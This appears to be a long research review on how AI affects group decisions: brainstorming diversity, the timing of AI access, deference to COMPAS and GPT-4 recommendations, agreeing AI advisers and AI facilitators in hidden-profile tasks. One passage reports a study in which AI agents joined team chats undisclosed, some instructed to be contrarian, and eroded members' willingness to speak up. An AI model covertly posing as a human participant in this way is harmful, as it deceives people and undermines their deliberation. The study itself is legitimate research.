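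The lowest score should worry committees most. Each idea came from a fresh session, as if 100 people had each asked the chatbot the same question and written down its first answer. A model writing a long list in one session can make each new idea different from the earlier ones, but it cannot do this across separate sessions. If three panel members each consult the same chatbot the evening before, they may arrive with the same idea and mistake this for independent agreement.

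A longer list of AI ideas helps, but slowly, and somebody has to read it. When Terwiesch and colleagues increased the number of AI ideas from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest AI idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711.

There is little evidence from people working in real groups. In *Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough*, Kamada, Manakitrungrueng and Yuizono (2025) studied groups of three that brainstormed by text chat for 15 minutes. On average, groups wrote 17.4 ideas of their own without AI and 8.1 with a chatbot in the conversation. With the chatbot, the groups' own ideas also varied less and overlapped less, but with only 24 participants both differences could be due to chance. The drop in the number of ideas was clear, and there was no detectable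 gain in quality. Kamada and colleagues suggest that members relied on the chatbot and made less effort.

### Evidence of widening

Seeing AI ideas can also make people's ideas more diverse. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) asked 844 volunteers for creative uses for everyday things such as a tyre or a shoe. Before answering, each person ranked example ideas. In the control condition, these were the six most recent ideas from earlier participants, so ideas passed along a chain of up to 20 people. In the other conditions, GPT-3.5 generated some or many of the examples.

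With many AI examples, the whole collection of ideas was more diverse than in the control condition. The effect was 0.31 when the AI's ideas were labelled and 0.26 when they were not, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. A few AI examples made little or no difference. The AI examples did not change how creative the individual ideas were.

The likely explanation is that ideas in the all-human chains became more alike over time as participants picked up on earlier ones, and AI examples interrupted this. The unaided participants in Meincke and colleagues' analysis had each submitted an idea without a chain of earlier answers to follow, so AI could only make their ideas more alike. This suggests that AI ideas narrow the thinking of people who would otherwise work separately, and widen it for people who are already copying each other, as in a meeting that has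 discussed the same proposal for half an hour. The volunteers in the chains also only saw the AI's ideas and then had to write their own, rather than asking a chatbot for an answer.

How the AI contributes also makes a difference. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people to find new uses for car parts such as cameras and speakers. Some worked without AI, and the others used GPT-4.1 in one of four ways. Experts from a car manufacturer rated the ideas. Diversity here means how far each idea was from the average of the others in its condition, so a high figure means little overlap between people's ideas.

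| Type of help | Idea quality | Diversity | Sense of ownership (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 |
| AI asks questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 |
| AI makes suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 |
| AI rewrites the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 |

Rewriting produced the best ideas but the least diverse. People supplied up to ten words and the AI wrote the rest. In 90% of a sample of 20 conversations, people accepted the result without developing it. In the question condition, the AI offered facts and analogies to help people think of alternatives, then asked questions about the one they chose. One participant started with using car cameras for video calls. After the AI mentioned that the cameras also work in low light and infrared, the idea became a threat-detection system. Compared with people's first ideas, diversity rose by 0.07 with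 questions, and fell by 0.03 with suggestions and 0.09 with rewriting.

A second experiment, in which 640 people invented products for students, was less favourable to questions. Questions again improved quality and led to more diverse ideas than one-step rewriting (d = 0.39), but suggestions had a larger advantage over one-step rewriting (d = 1.04). Questions also had no clear advantage in diversity over AI rewriting done in several steps. Together, the experiments show that questions can improve ideas while keeping them more varied than a one-step rewrite does, but not that questions always beat suggestions. Questions also took more effort, with participants in the first experiment rating the mental workload at 60 out of 100, compared with 41 for rewriting. Maier and colleagues tested individuals, so it is still unknown whether committees would benefit.

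### Before or after the screen

These experiments varied whether people had AI and what it did for them. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied when a team had it. They argue that the key factor is whether an option arrives before or after the *screen*, when a group compares its alternatives and keeps a few.

They randomly assigned 148 three-person teams of students in China to five schedules of access to the same language model, DeepSeek V3.2. Each team had 40 minutes to design products that combined two everyday things, such as shoes and a map. The platform enforced three stages: 15 minutes to search for ideas, 15 to select and develop the best ones, and 10 to review the result. The screen came at the end of the search stage. Members communicated by text chat, and only the member who asked the AI a question could see its answer. Four experts rated every proposal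 without knowing which schedule the team had followed.

| When the team had AI | Expert rating | Ideas held at the screen | Share of those ideas used | Proposals submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.39 | 3.9 | 32% | 2.1 |
| Search stage | 4.88 | 19.8 | 32% | 2.9 |
| Selection stage | 4.52 | 3.8 | 11% | 3.6 |
| Throughout | 4.87 | 12.5 | 25% | 2.5 |
| Search stage, with a warning against over-reliance | 4.71 | 13.6 | – | – |

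Teams with early access to the AI scored 0.36 points higher than teams with late access (g = 0.62, p = 0.018), although both had it for 15 minutes and sent it about the same number of queries. Teams with early access also clearly beat teams with no AI (g = 0.83), while the 0.13-point gain from late access could easily be chance. Teams with continuous access did as well as those with early access, so having AI during selection did no harm to teams that had already used it to search.

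Teams that got the AI late used it to search for ideas again. In the selection stage, they were told to choose and develop their best ideas, but they used 29% of their queries to ask for new ones, compared with 11% for teams with continuous access. They then dropped most of their earlier work. Only 5% of their submitted text matched anything they had before screening, compared with 71% for teams with early access. The late teams submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, with no detectable improvement in quality.

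Late-access teams also put 9.6% of the AI's ideas and passages into their submissions without ever mentioning them in the team chat, compared with 3.9% for early-access teams. In a three-member committee, this would mean that two members approved something they had never discussed.

### Why the screen matters

Huang and colleagues explain these results with a model that is easy to work through if the quality of each idea is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Human and AI ideas are equally good on average. Of N ideas, the best has an expected quality of N/(N + 1), the next best (N − 1)/(N + 1), and so on, so the best k of them average

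1 − (k + 1) / (2(N + 1))

A team without AI keeps 2 of its 4 ideas, and these average 1 − 3/10 = 0.70. A team with early access keeps 2 of 20, and these average 1 − 3/42 = 0.93. A team with late access also keeps 2 of 4, but then adds 2 new ideas without comparing them. The new ideas average 0.50, so the team's four proposals average 0.60.

The late team is therefore 0.33 behind the early team. It loses 0.23 because it had fewer ideas to choose from and 0.10 because the unscreened ideas lower its average. It may also lose quality because four proposals share the development time that two would have had, though the AI's help can make up for this.

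A sensible team might still keep an idea it has not compared with the others, because near the deadline the time needed to compare may be better spent improving existing proposals. If the team also expects some credit for each proposal, it keeps the new one. The model also explains why late teams kept searching: a team whose proposals average 0.70 loses less by adding an average idea than one whose proposals average 0.93. In a numerical example, Huang and colleagues predicted 4.8 late requests for new ideas from teams without early access and 2.1 from teams with it. The actual averages were 4.1 for late access and 1.2 for continuous access.

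Unlike teams in the model, the real teams that got AI late mostly replaced their first set of ideas with the late ones instead of combining the two. If a late team kept only unscreened ideas, its average in the model would be 0.50, well below the 0.70 of a team without AI, but the experts did not rate late teams any lower than teams without AI. Either the teams were not very good at picking the best of their four ideas, or the AI's help with development made up the difference. The more reliable lesson is that a team that gets AI late never has 20 ideas to choose from.

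Making late ideas compete would recover part of the loss. If the team compares its two late ideas with the two it has already chosen and keeps the best two, it ends up with the best two of six, which average 0.79 instead of 0.60. The formula also shows why having many ideas is not enough. If the 20 ideas are really five ideas in four wordings each, the best two distinct ideas average only 0.75. A team that can't tell good ideas from bad ones will average 0.50 however many ideas it has.

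### Quality is not the same as control

The timing result is credible but not certain. It holds after the statistical correction that Huang and colleagues chose in advance (adjusted p = 0.048), but not after two stricter ones (0.086 and 0.107). The AI's instructions also changed with the stage, from producing ideas to refining them, so the comparison of early and late access does not completely isolate the effect of timing. The comparison of late and continuous access avoids this problem, because both groups of teams had the same AI with the same instructions during selection. Finally, the teams had a reason to add proposals, as people in many workplaces do, because they knew that quantity would count a little towards their score.

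Who judges the proposals also affects the result. Huang and colleagues had ten language models score every proposal with the experts' criteria. The models' scores also showed a benefit from AI access, but no advantage to having it early. The gap between early and late access was 0.59 standard deviations in the experts' scores and −0.08 in the models'. A small part of this difference arises because the experts marked a team down more than the models did for each additional proposal. The experts agreed only moderately with one another, but the advantage of early access remained whichever expert Huang and colleagues left out. An organisation that used AI to score its teams' proposals would probably conclude that timing made no difference. Rewarding teams for the number of proposals would mislead it too, because a bonus of just 0.1 points per proposal is enough to put late access ahead of no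 AI.

These scores measure creative quality, not whether the team controlled the outcome, and early access looks less good for control. Of the 19.8 ideas that early teams had at the screen, 18.6 came from the AI. The teams wrote only 1.3 ideas themselves, down from 3.9 without AI. The AI therefore wrote nearly all the options under the schedule with the highest ratings. These teams were still much better off than a committee with a single proposal, because they could choose among 20 ideas. But if the AI never suggested what a member cared about most, there was a good chance that nobody did.

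The warning against over-reliance reduced the share of submitted sentences that closely matched the AI's output from 65% to 47%, and the drop in ratings was small enough that it could be due to chance.

### Putting the option set together

Each member of the ward teams should write down their own ideas before anyone opens the chatbot, because early access tends to crowd out some ideas. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by Qin and others in which writers who consulted a language model before thinking for themselves converged on its suggestions, while those who consulted it afterwards did not. Meincke told the business school publication Knowledge at Wharton that starting with human ideas may help teams move in different directions. None of these studies tested the full sequence of human ideas, AI ideas and then screening in real teams, but each part has some support.

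The AI should then start by asking questions, such as which nurses left last year, what each of them would have needed to stay, and which of the team's ideas would have helped. Answering them takes more effort than reading a list of suggestions, so this approach makes sense for important decisions but not for minor ones like choosing a caterer.

AI suggestions come next, while the list of options is still open. The team should vary its requests, for example by asking what a night-shift nurse with small children would propose, what would work with no extra money, and how to solve a problem the staff have named. It can also put the same questions to models from different companies. One shared session is better than three private ones, because everyone sees the answers and the model can avoid repeating earlier suggestions.

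The team then needs to screen all the options together, merging duplicates and comparing the rest against the same criteria, whether a person or the AI proposed them. After that, members can use the AI to develop the options they have kept. If somebody proposes a new option at this stage, the team has to judge it against those already chosen before adding it to the proposal, even if this means postponing the decision. If there is no time to do this, the team should leave the new option out.

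Finally, the team should record where each option came from: who or what proposed it, which request produced it, when it arrived, and whether every member saw it before the screen. If the AI rewrote a member's idea, the record should include the original wording. The ward can then see that 17 of its 20 options came from a single request, or that the winning one arrived after the screen. The team can keep the record closed while members compare the options, because labels can affect what people adopt. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment, participants who did not consider themselves creative borrowed less from a large set of AI ideas when the ideas were labeled as coming from AI, while participants who did paid no attention to the labels.

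## How groups come to follow a recommendation

The hospital's panel has screened its options, and the software recommends one of the two finalists. The panel can appoint her without deciding to trust the software. The chair reads the recommendation out first because it is at the top of the page, so the discussion starts with whether the software is right rather than what the ward needs. Members argue for and against the recommended candidate, and the other finalist comes up mainly as an objection. Someone who already preferred the recommended candidate mentions that the software also picked her, which sounds like a second opinion. If the panel is still split late in the afternoon, somebody suggests following the recommendation, and everyone can accept that without giving way to a colleague.

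### What groups said to each other

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) found each of these steps in the chat logs of an early experiment comparing groups with individuals. They recruited 326 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to read short profiles of criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predict whether each would reoffend within two years. Each profile listed eight facts, including age, race, previous offences and the current charge. It came with a yes-or-no prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool that Florida, New York, California and other states have used.

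All participants first practised alone on eight cases and learned after each one whether they and COMPAS had been right. COMPAS was right on five. Then 93 people judged six more cases alone, while 92 groups discussed six cases by text chat and had to agree on an answer before moving on. Participants earned 40 cents for each correct answer.

Every group's chat opened with an automatic message giving COMPAS's prediction. Many discussions began with a member agreeing or disagreeing with it. Other members cited a clean or long criminal record to defend or attack the prediction. Some reached a view from the profile and added that the prediction matched it, and some reposted the prediction in case the others had forgotten it. In one group, a member thought that a man who had stolen a car might reoffend, and another thought he would not. A third wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the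 machine." The first then said they weren't sure and would go along with the others.

Chiang and colleagues quote examples without counting them, and some groups never mentioned the prediction. The logs therefore show that these steps happen, but not how often they happen or how much each one matters.

Using the system to break ties could make groups match its answers much more often, even if nobody trusts it very much. Suppose two people judge a yes-or-no case by guessing. Either of them alone would match the system's answer half the time. As a pair, they disagree half the time. If they then adopt the system's answer, they match it every time they disagree and half the time they agree, or 75% overall, though neither has become more inclined to believe it. This may be relevant to the experiment, because 43 of the 92 groups had shrunk to two members after someone dropped out, and two people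 who disagree have no majority.

### More reliance, but no better judgment

Groups gave the same answer as COMPAS in 73% of cases, compared with 60% for individuals. They over-relied on it more than individuals did (0.68 against 0.53) and under-relied on it less (0.24 against 0.37). All three differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Groups were right 57.8% of the time and individuals 55.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

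Discussion made people follow COMPAS's predictions more often but didn't make them better at telling which ones were correct. Groups followed 76% of the correct predictions and 68% of the wrong ones, a gap of 8 percentage points. Individuals followed 63% and 53%, a gap of 10 points.

Whether this extra deference pays depends on how often the system is right. Call that probability p. A group gets a case right if it follows a correct recommendation or rejects a wrong one, so its expected accuracy is

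0.76p + 0.32(1 − p)

and the figure for an individual is

0.63p + 0.47(1 − p)

Groups gain 0.13 when the system is right and lose 0.15 when it is wrong. They break even when the probability p that the system is right is about 0.54 (0.13p = 0.15(1 − p)).

| How often the system is right | Groups | Individuals | Following every recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 49.6% | 53.4% | 40% |
| 60% | 58.4% | 56.6% | 60% |
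| 90% | 71.6% | 61.4% | 90% |

COMPAS was right on 56.7% of the pool from which Chiang and colleagues drew their six cases. That is just above break-even, so following COMPAS more often made little difference to accuracy.

The calculation assumes that reliance stays fixed as p changes, but reliance would probably change when p is very high or very low. People would follow a system more than these groups followed COMPAS if they had watched it get nine out of ten practice cases right, and they might ignore one they had watched fail most of the time. The calculation also treats both kinds of error as equally harmful. Because the results varied so much between participants, the break-even point is imprecise and could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

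The last column shows that groups should not simply defer less. With a system that is right 90% of the time, groups like these would beat individuals by 10 points but do 18 points worse than if they had followed every recommendation. They would be more accurate than the system only if it were right less than about 57% of the time. The groups lacked a way to tell which recommendations to reject. The hospital also doesn't know what p is when its software chooses between two finalists.

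### Confidence, credit and diversity

Groups sometimes rejected COMPAS's predictions. When they rejected a wrong one, members rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for individuals. Individuals were much less confident when they disagreed with COMPAS than when they agreed with it, but groups showed no similar drop.

In one of the chats, the first member thought the case could go either way and noted that the machine predicted reoffending. Another objected that this was only a second offence and that the first had been as a juvenile, and the rest agreed at once. Chiang and colleagues conjecture that groups defer to the AI when their members hold weak and conflicting opinions, and override it when one member feels strongly that it is wrong. If so, the hospital's panel will catch a bad recommendation only if someone has a reason to object and speaks up. The member who used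 to work with the other finalist has such a reason.

After the experiment, participants learned the correct answers and divided the credit or blame for each decision among themselves, the AI (COMPAS) and any teammates. Chiang and colleagues scaled the shares so that 1 means an equal share. For correct decisions, individuals gave themselves 1.10 and the AI 0.89, while group members gave themselves 1.01 and the AI 0.96. The difference came mainly from cases in which the AI had been right. For wrong decisions, working in a group made no detectable difference to how much people blamed themselves or the AI. Giving the AI slightly more credit for successes but no more blame for failures could, over many decisions, lead a committee to overrate it, though the experiment was too short to show this.

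The results on fairness are mildly reassuring. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending for 44.4% of the Black defendants and 11.1% of the White ones. Groups followed COMPAS more than individuals did, but their accuracy differed less by race. Groups were 1.8 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants than for White ones, while individuals were 14 points less accurate. The accuracy gap was one of three main measures of fairness, and the other two showed no difference between groups and individuals.

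Diverse groups appeared to resist COMPAS more. Chiang and colleagues called a group diverse if no two members were alike in how a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge affected their unaided predictions. The 13 diverse groups followed COMPAS 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups. But the diverse groups were no more accurate, and they treated defendants whose profiles differed only in race less equally. Groups of two also meet the definition more easily, because only one pair has to differ, so the result may partly reflect group size and is too weak to guide the choice of a panel.

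The experiment has other limits as a model of a committee. The members were anonymous strangers with no expertise, and the task was so hard that people in a pilot study without AI were right only 47.5% of the time. The members also saw the prediction before forming a view, so the results do not show what would have happened if they had voted first.

Later experiments have mostly tested one person at a time, but they help to explain why people follow recommendations. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about teaching and included a control condition without AI. On questions that the AI got wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more errors than people who did not, so some of their errors were ones they would not have made otherwise. When the AI gave only its answer, tutors went wrong on 66% of these questions and members of the public on 75.5%,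 so expertise gave limited protection. When the AI gave its reasoning in writing, there was no detectable difference between tutors and members of the public.

### Persuasive reasons

A recommendation with reasons may be safer than one without, because people can check the reasons. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested this with 72 experts and 156 other volunteers who screened 48 real entries to a global health competition. GPT-4 recommended passing or rejecting each entry. Screeners saw no AI output, the recommendation alone, or the recommendation with a written rationale. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the AI's.

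| AI's recommendation | No AI shown | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject | 38% | 60% | 65% |
| Reject on subjective grounds | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Screeners who never saw the AI's advice still made the same decision as the AI 54% of the time. Seeing the advice raised agreement by about 20 points. Across all three conditions, 67% of decisions matched the AI's, but this figure includes the screeners who never saw the advice, so it doesn't measure how often people accepted it.

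GPT-4's reasons made little difference to agreement overall, but a large difference where screeners had the least to check. When it rejected an entry on measurable criteria, about 80% of screeners agreed, with or without its reasons. When it rejected an entry on a matter of judgment, adding reasons raised agreement by 12 points, and experts were no less affected than the other volunteers. Appointing a ward manager involves many matters of judgment, such as whether a candidate "lacks strategic vision", which a panel cannot look up the way it can look up whether she has managed a budget.

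The extra agreement did not lead to better choices. In the judgment of outside experts, screeners who saw only the recommendation selected better entries than those who also saw the rationale. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, found that screeners did better with either form of AI help than without it, but that adding rationales to the recommendations brought no further improvement. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) describes a newer version, in which rationales led screeners to reject more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The versions differ on whether recommendations with rationales are better than no AI, but none found that the rationales improved decisions.

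Even a neutral explanation can make people rely more on an AI's prediction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either a person's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Neutral explanations clearly increased reliance, while the extremely persuasive ones had a weaker effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. No style improved accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, people's reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on correct ones.

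Reasons can still help someone who investigates them. Screeners who saw GPT-4's rationales were more likely to overrule a rejection on measurable grounds if they clicked around the entry more, although this may be because people who already disagreed looked harder. Neither experiment involved a discussion. In a meeting, a rationale could also give anyone who favours the recommendation an argument to read out. The groups judging defendants got only a yes or no from COMPAS, so they had to find their own arguments.

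### Several AI advisers that agree

A cautious panel might ask three AI systems instead of one. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how this affects individuals. In the main study, 260 people in Japan each made 50 yes-or-no predictions about strangers' incomes, reoffending or interest in a second date. They gave an answer, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right on exactly 70% of the cases, with explanations written by GPT-4o. People's first answers were right 64% of the time.

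Three advisers led to better final answers than one in the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task (68% against 64%), but not to detectably better ones in the reoffending task. Five advisers were no better than one in any task.

Whether the advisers agreed mattered more. With three advisers, people were much more likely to change their answer to match a unanimous panel than a panel split two to one. They also gave up more correct answers when the panel was unanimous but wrong.

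| Task | Switched to a unanimous panel | Switched to a two-to-one majority | Kept a correct answer against a unanimous panel | Kept a correct answer against a two-to-one majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

When one of five advisers dissented, switching fell from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task. The fall on the income task was smaller and could be due to chance. A three-to-two split reduced people's confidence on the income and reoffending tasks and did not improve their accuracy on any task.

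Some of this is sensible, because unanimous panels were right more often than split ones, so a person with no time to think would do well to follow them. Tsuchiya and Baba argue that social pressure also played a part, because in some conditions the people who switched most were those who felt pressured or thought the AI was more intelligent than they were. Giving the advisers faces, names and a chatty tone made no detectable difference to how much people relied on them.

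Agreement among advisers is stronger evidence when they don't make the same mistakes. Three independent advisers that are each right 70% of the time will all be right in 34.3% of cases and all wrong in 2.7%, so when all three agree, they are right 93% of the time. Three copies of one adviser always agree but are still right only 70% of the time, and the panel can't tell from the agreement which kind of advisers it has.

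### AI participants nobody knows about

An AI system can also influence a group whose members do not know it is there. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, put 905 people into three-member teams that chatted by text for ten minutes. The teams ranked survival equipment, discussed an ethical dilemma or wrote a story. In some teams, one or two members were AI agents instructed to be either supportive or contrarian. All members had ordinary first names, and the researchers did not tell participants that any of their teammates might be artificial.

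Participants were poor at spotting the AI agents, but the agents still affected their teams. Contrarian agents lowered discussion quality and members' psychological safety, meaning their sense that they could speak up without risk. Supportive agents improved the discussion and left psychological safety unchanged. These effects remained after Yan and colleagues controlled for how well each person could detect AI.

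Strictly speaking, people cannot defer to a system they do not know about, and the findings concern how people talked and felt, not whether they adopted the AI's answer. But a group relies on members who are willing to object, and a hidden AI can make them less willing without anyone knowing to discount what it says. Few committees will have a secret AI member. It is more likely that a member will paste a chatbot's arguments into the group chat under her own name, although her colleagues can at least question her about them.

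### Habit

The groups in Chiang and colleagues' experiment deferred to COMPAS even though they had just watched it get three of eight cases wrong. People have a much better reason to stop checking a system after a long run of correct advice. The HBS AI Institute describes a field experiment with recruiters by its researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua. He warns that workers may "fall asleep at the wheel" and follow an AI without deliberation if it seems too good.

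Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the more reliable an AI system becomes, the harder and more expensive it can be for an employer to motivate people to oversee it, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When better AI makes oversight harder*. Suppose each recommendation takes 20 minutes to check. If one in ten is wrong, a reviewer who misses nothing finds an error about every three hours. If one in 200 is wrong, she finds one about every 67 hours. She then has good reason to think that checking is a waste of time, although an error that gets through could be expensive.

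Habit is hard to identify from outside because it looks the same as justified trust. Spain's VioGén system scores the risk of repeat violence in domestic-abuse cases. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* cites an audit which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation 95% of the time. The officers may have checked each score and found it sound, or they may have stopped checking, and the 95% figure doesn't show which.

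### When people use good advice too little

People do not always follow an AI's recommendation. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 121 people predicted from short company reports whether a share price would rise or fall. Participants answered, saw an AI's prediction, and answered again. When the AI disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 32% of the time. The rate was 23% for those who had been confident and 42% for those who had not.

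Telling people that the AI was 80% accurate, instead of 51%, raised the overall figure only from 27% to 36%. If the AI really was 80% accurate, and a participant was right 60% of the time and made errors unrelated to the AI's, the AI would be right in 73% of their disagreements. The participant should therefore have switched every time they disagreed. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites earlier work in which people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI.

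Much of the apparent contradiction between this and people following COMPAS 60% or 73% of the time comes from what the researchers counted. Takayanagi and colleagues counted only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first, whereas the COMPAS figures include cases in which people would have given the same answer anyway. In the pilot study without AI, people's answers matched COMPAS's 42.3% of the time. If seeing the prediction never drove anyone away from it, individuals in the main experiment adopted it in about 31% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, since (60 − 42.3) ÷ 57.7 = 0.31. That is almost the same as the 32% for share prices and close to the 33% that Tsuchiya and Baba found for a single adviser on reoffending.

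The same calculation for groups gives 53%, though this estimate is rougher because nobody measured what the groups would have decided without COMPAS. Still, it suggests that a person alone tends to keep her own answer about two times in three, and that a group gives way more easily. A group with one very confident member might be the exception. If the others give in as quickly as they did in the chat about the juvenile offence, her objection could lead the group to reject a good recommendation as easily as a bad one.

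A panel is also unlikely to learn whether it tends to favor or discount the software's advice by asking members how they feel about the software. *Annie, Are You Okay?* describes a study in which radiologists thought less of the same advice when it was labeled as coming from AI, but relied on it just as much.

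## Running the discussion with an AI facilitator

One member of the hospital's panel used to work with the finalist the software did not recommend, and knows how she handled a staffing crisis. The rest of the panel will hear about it only if that member mentions it. An AI facilitator could ask every member what they know that isn't in the files. It could also leave the staffing crisis out of its summary of the discussion.

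Hidden-profile tasks test whether groups bring out knowledge of this sort. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, asked groups of five to choose which of three invented cities should host a large sporting event. They wrote ten facts about each city and gave each member about half of the 30. Counting 1 for a good point, −1 for a bad one and 0 for a neutral one gives these totals:

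| Facts counted | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Blue's | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Green's | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Orange's | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Pink's | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Red's | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Eldoron beats Myloria by 6 to 2 when all the facts are counted, but Myloria ranks first on the facts each member knows. If the five members voted before talking, they would choose Myloria unanimously. This is because five of Eldoron's seven good points are known to only one member each, while most members know most of Myloria's good points and few know its drawbacks. No method of counting the members' initial opinions would select Eldoron, because no member favors it yet.

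### More facts, same decisions

Alsobay and colleagues ran this task with 1,475 people in 281 groups, who discussed it by text chat for ten minutes. Some groups had no help, and some saw a single reminder at the start that members might have different information. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth participant with no special training or GPT-4o. Neither kind of facilitator had any facts about the cities. Both had the same instructions to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of the pros and cons. GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

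| Help | Every member shared a fact | Would have chosen Eldoron by adding up the facts mentioned | Chose Eldoron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| Reminder | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| AI facilitator | 61% | 63% | 23% |

Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more facts than unaided groups (d = 0.61) and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator, without sending more messages. This is probably because GPT-4o called on quiet people. It addressed a member directly in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. But the groups did not make clearly better choices, since the differences in the last column could all be due to chance.

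The third column suggests why. Even without help, 60% of groups mentioned enough facts to put Eldoron ahead, but only about half as many chose it. When Alsobay and colleagues modelled the choices, a point for or against Myloria had 86% more effect than one for or against Eldoron. Members had all arrived favouring Myloria and may have kept giving more weight to what they heard about it, which would explain why two or three extra facts made little difference.

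The groups might also have disagreed with the scoring. They were asked to choose using reasonable criteria, so a group that cared a lot about nightlife could prefer Myloria without being wrong. Most committees are in the same position, because they aren't told how much weight to give each criterion.

### A facilitator that waits for a reason

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, got a much better result with a facilitator that steps in only when the conversation seems to need it. It works like this:

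1. Every ten seconds, the system checks the group's chat for new messages.
2. If it finds one, GPT-5 reads the conversation and scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be at that moment. A summary scores higher when members are discussing several things at once or repeating themselves. A nudge scores higher when someone has been silent for eight to ten lines. A challenge to the favourite scores higher when everybody agrees quickly without looking at alternatives.
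3. If the highest score is 70 or below, the system stays silent. The scoring guide describes 60 to 70 as moderate need and 80 to 100 as strong need.
4. If the highest score is above 70, GPT-5 writes a message of that type in fewer than 75 words.
5. The system checks the chat again. If someone has posted in the meantime, it discards the message and starts over.
6. Otherwise it delivers the message, either to the whole group or, in another version, privately to one member, who has a facilitator of their own.

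Suppose three members settle on a candidate within a minute, and the scores are 30 for a summary, 55 for a nudge and 85 for a challenge. The group gets a challenge. If the challenge had scored 70, the group would have got no intervention.

In the experiment, 138 groups of three each chose between three candidates for a professorship. The candidates had ratings on ten attributes, and participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Candidate A had four and the others had three each. All members saw the ratings for four of the attributes, and each saw two more that the others did not. The facilitator was never given the ratings, but the shared version was told which member held which attributes, so it could ask the right person about a candidate's teaching.

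Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) voted unanimously for A. With private facilitators, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), and the result was the same with a shared facilitator. Each gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.022).

### Better judgment or easier agreement?

Córdova and colleagues counted a group as right only if all three members voted for the best candidate. A facilitator can increase the number of right groups by improving people's judgment, but also simply by getting more groups to agree, in which case unanimous mistakes should become more common too. The paper does not report the number of unanimous mistakes, but it can be worked out from the odds ratios for unanimity, 4.11 and 4.75, which imply 23, 37 and 38 unanimous groups.

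| Vote | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for another candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Unanimous mistakes rose from 17% of groups without a facilitator to 25% with one, though with so few groups this could easily be chance. Unanimous groups were right about as often in both conditions, 65% of the time without a facilitator and 69% with one. But more groups reached unanimity with a facilitator, more than four in five compared with half without one.

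When a real committee splits two to one, the majority usually wins. If the best candidate had won in, say, a third of the split groups, accuracy would have risen from 49% to 63%. That improvement would still be worthwhile, but it is a little over half the reported gain.

Córdova and colleagues also checked whether the facts each member had seen by the end of the discussion favored the best candidate, A. This was true for all three members in 15 of the unaided groups, 12 of the groups with private facilitators and 19 of those with a shared one. The shared facilitator brought out more of the relevant private facts (2.3 on average, against 1.7 without help). The private facilitators produced no clear increase, yet their groups did just as well. So at least some of the improvement came from groups choosing A even though not every member had seen the full case for it.

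This would help explain why the city experiment turned out differently. In the hiring task, each member's own facts favoured a different candidate, so one of the three started out preferring the right one. A group that settled on one member's favourite therefore had a fair chance of choosing the best candidate. In the city task, everyone started out preferring the wrong city, Myloria, so making it easier to agree could only make the group more likely to choose it.

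| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Members whose own facts favoured the best option | None of five | One of three |
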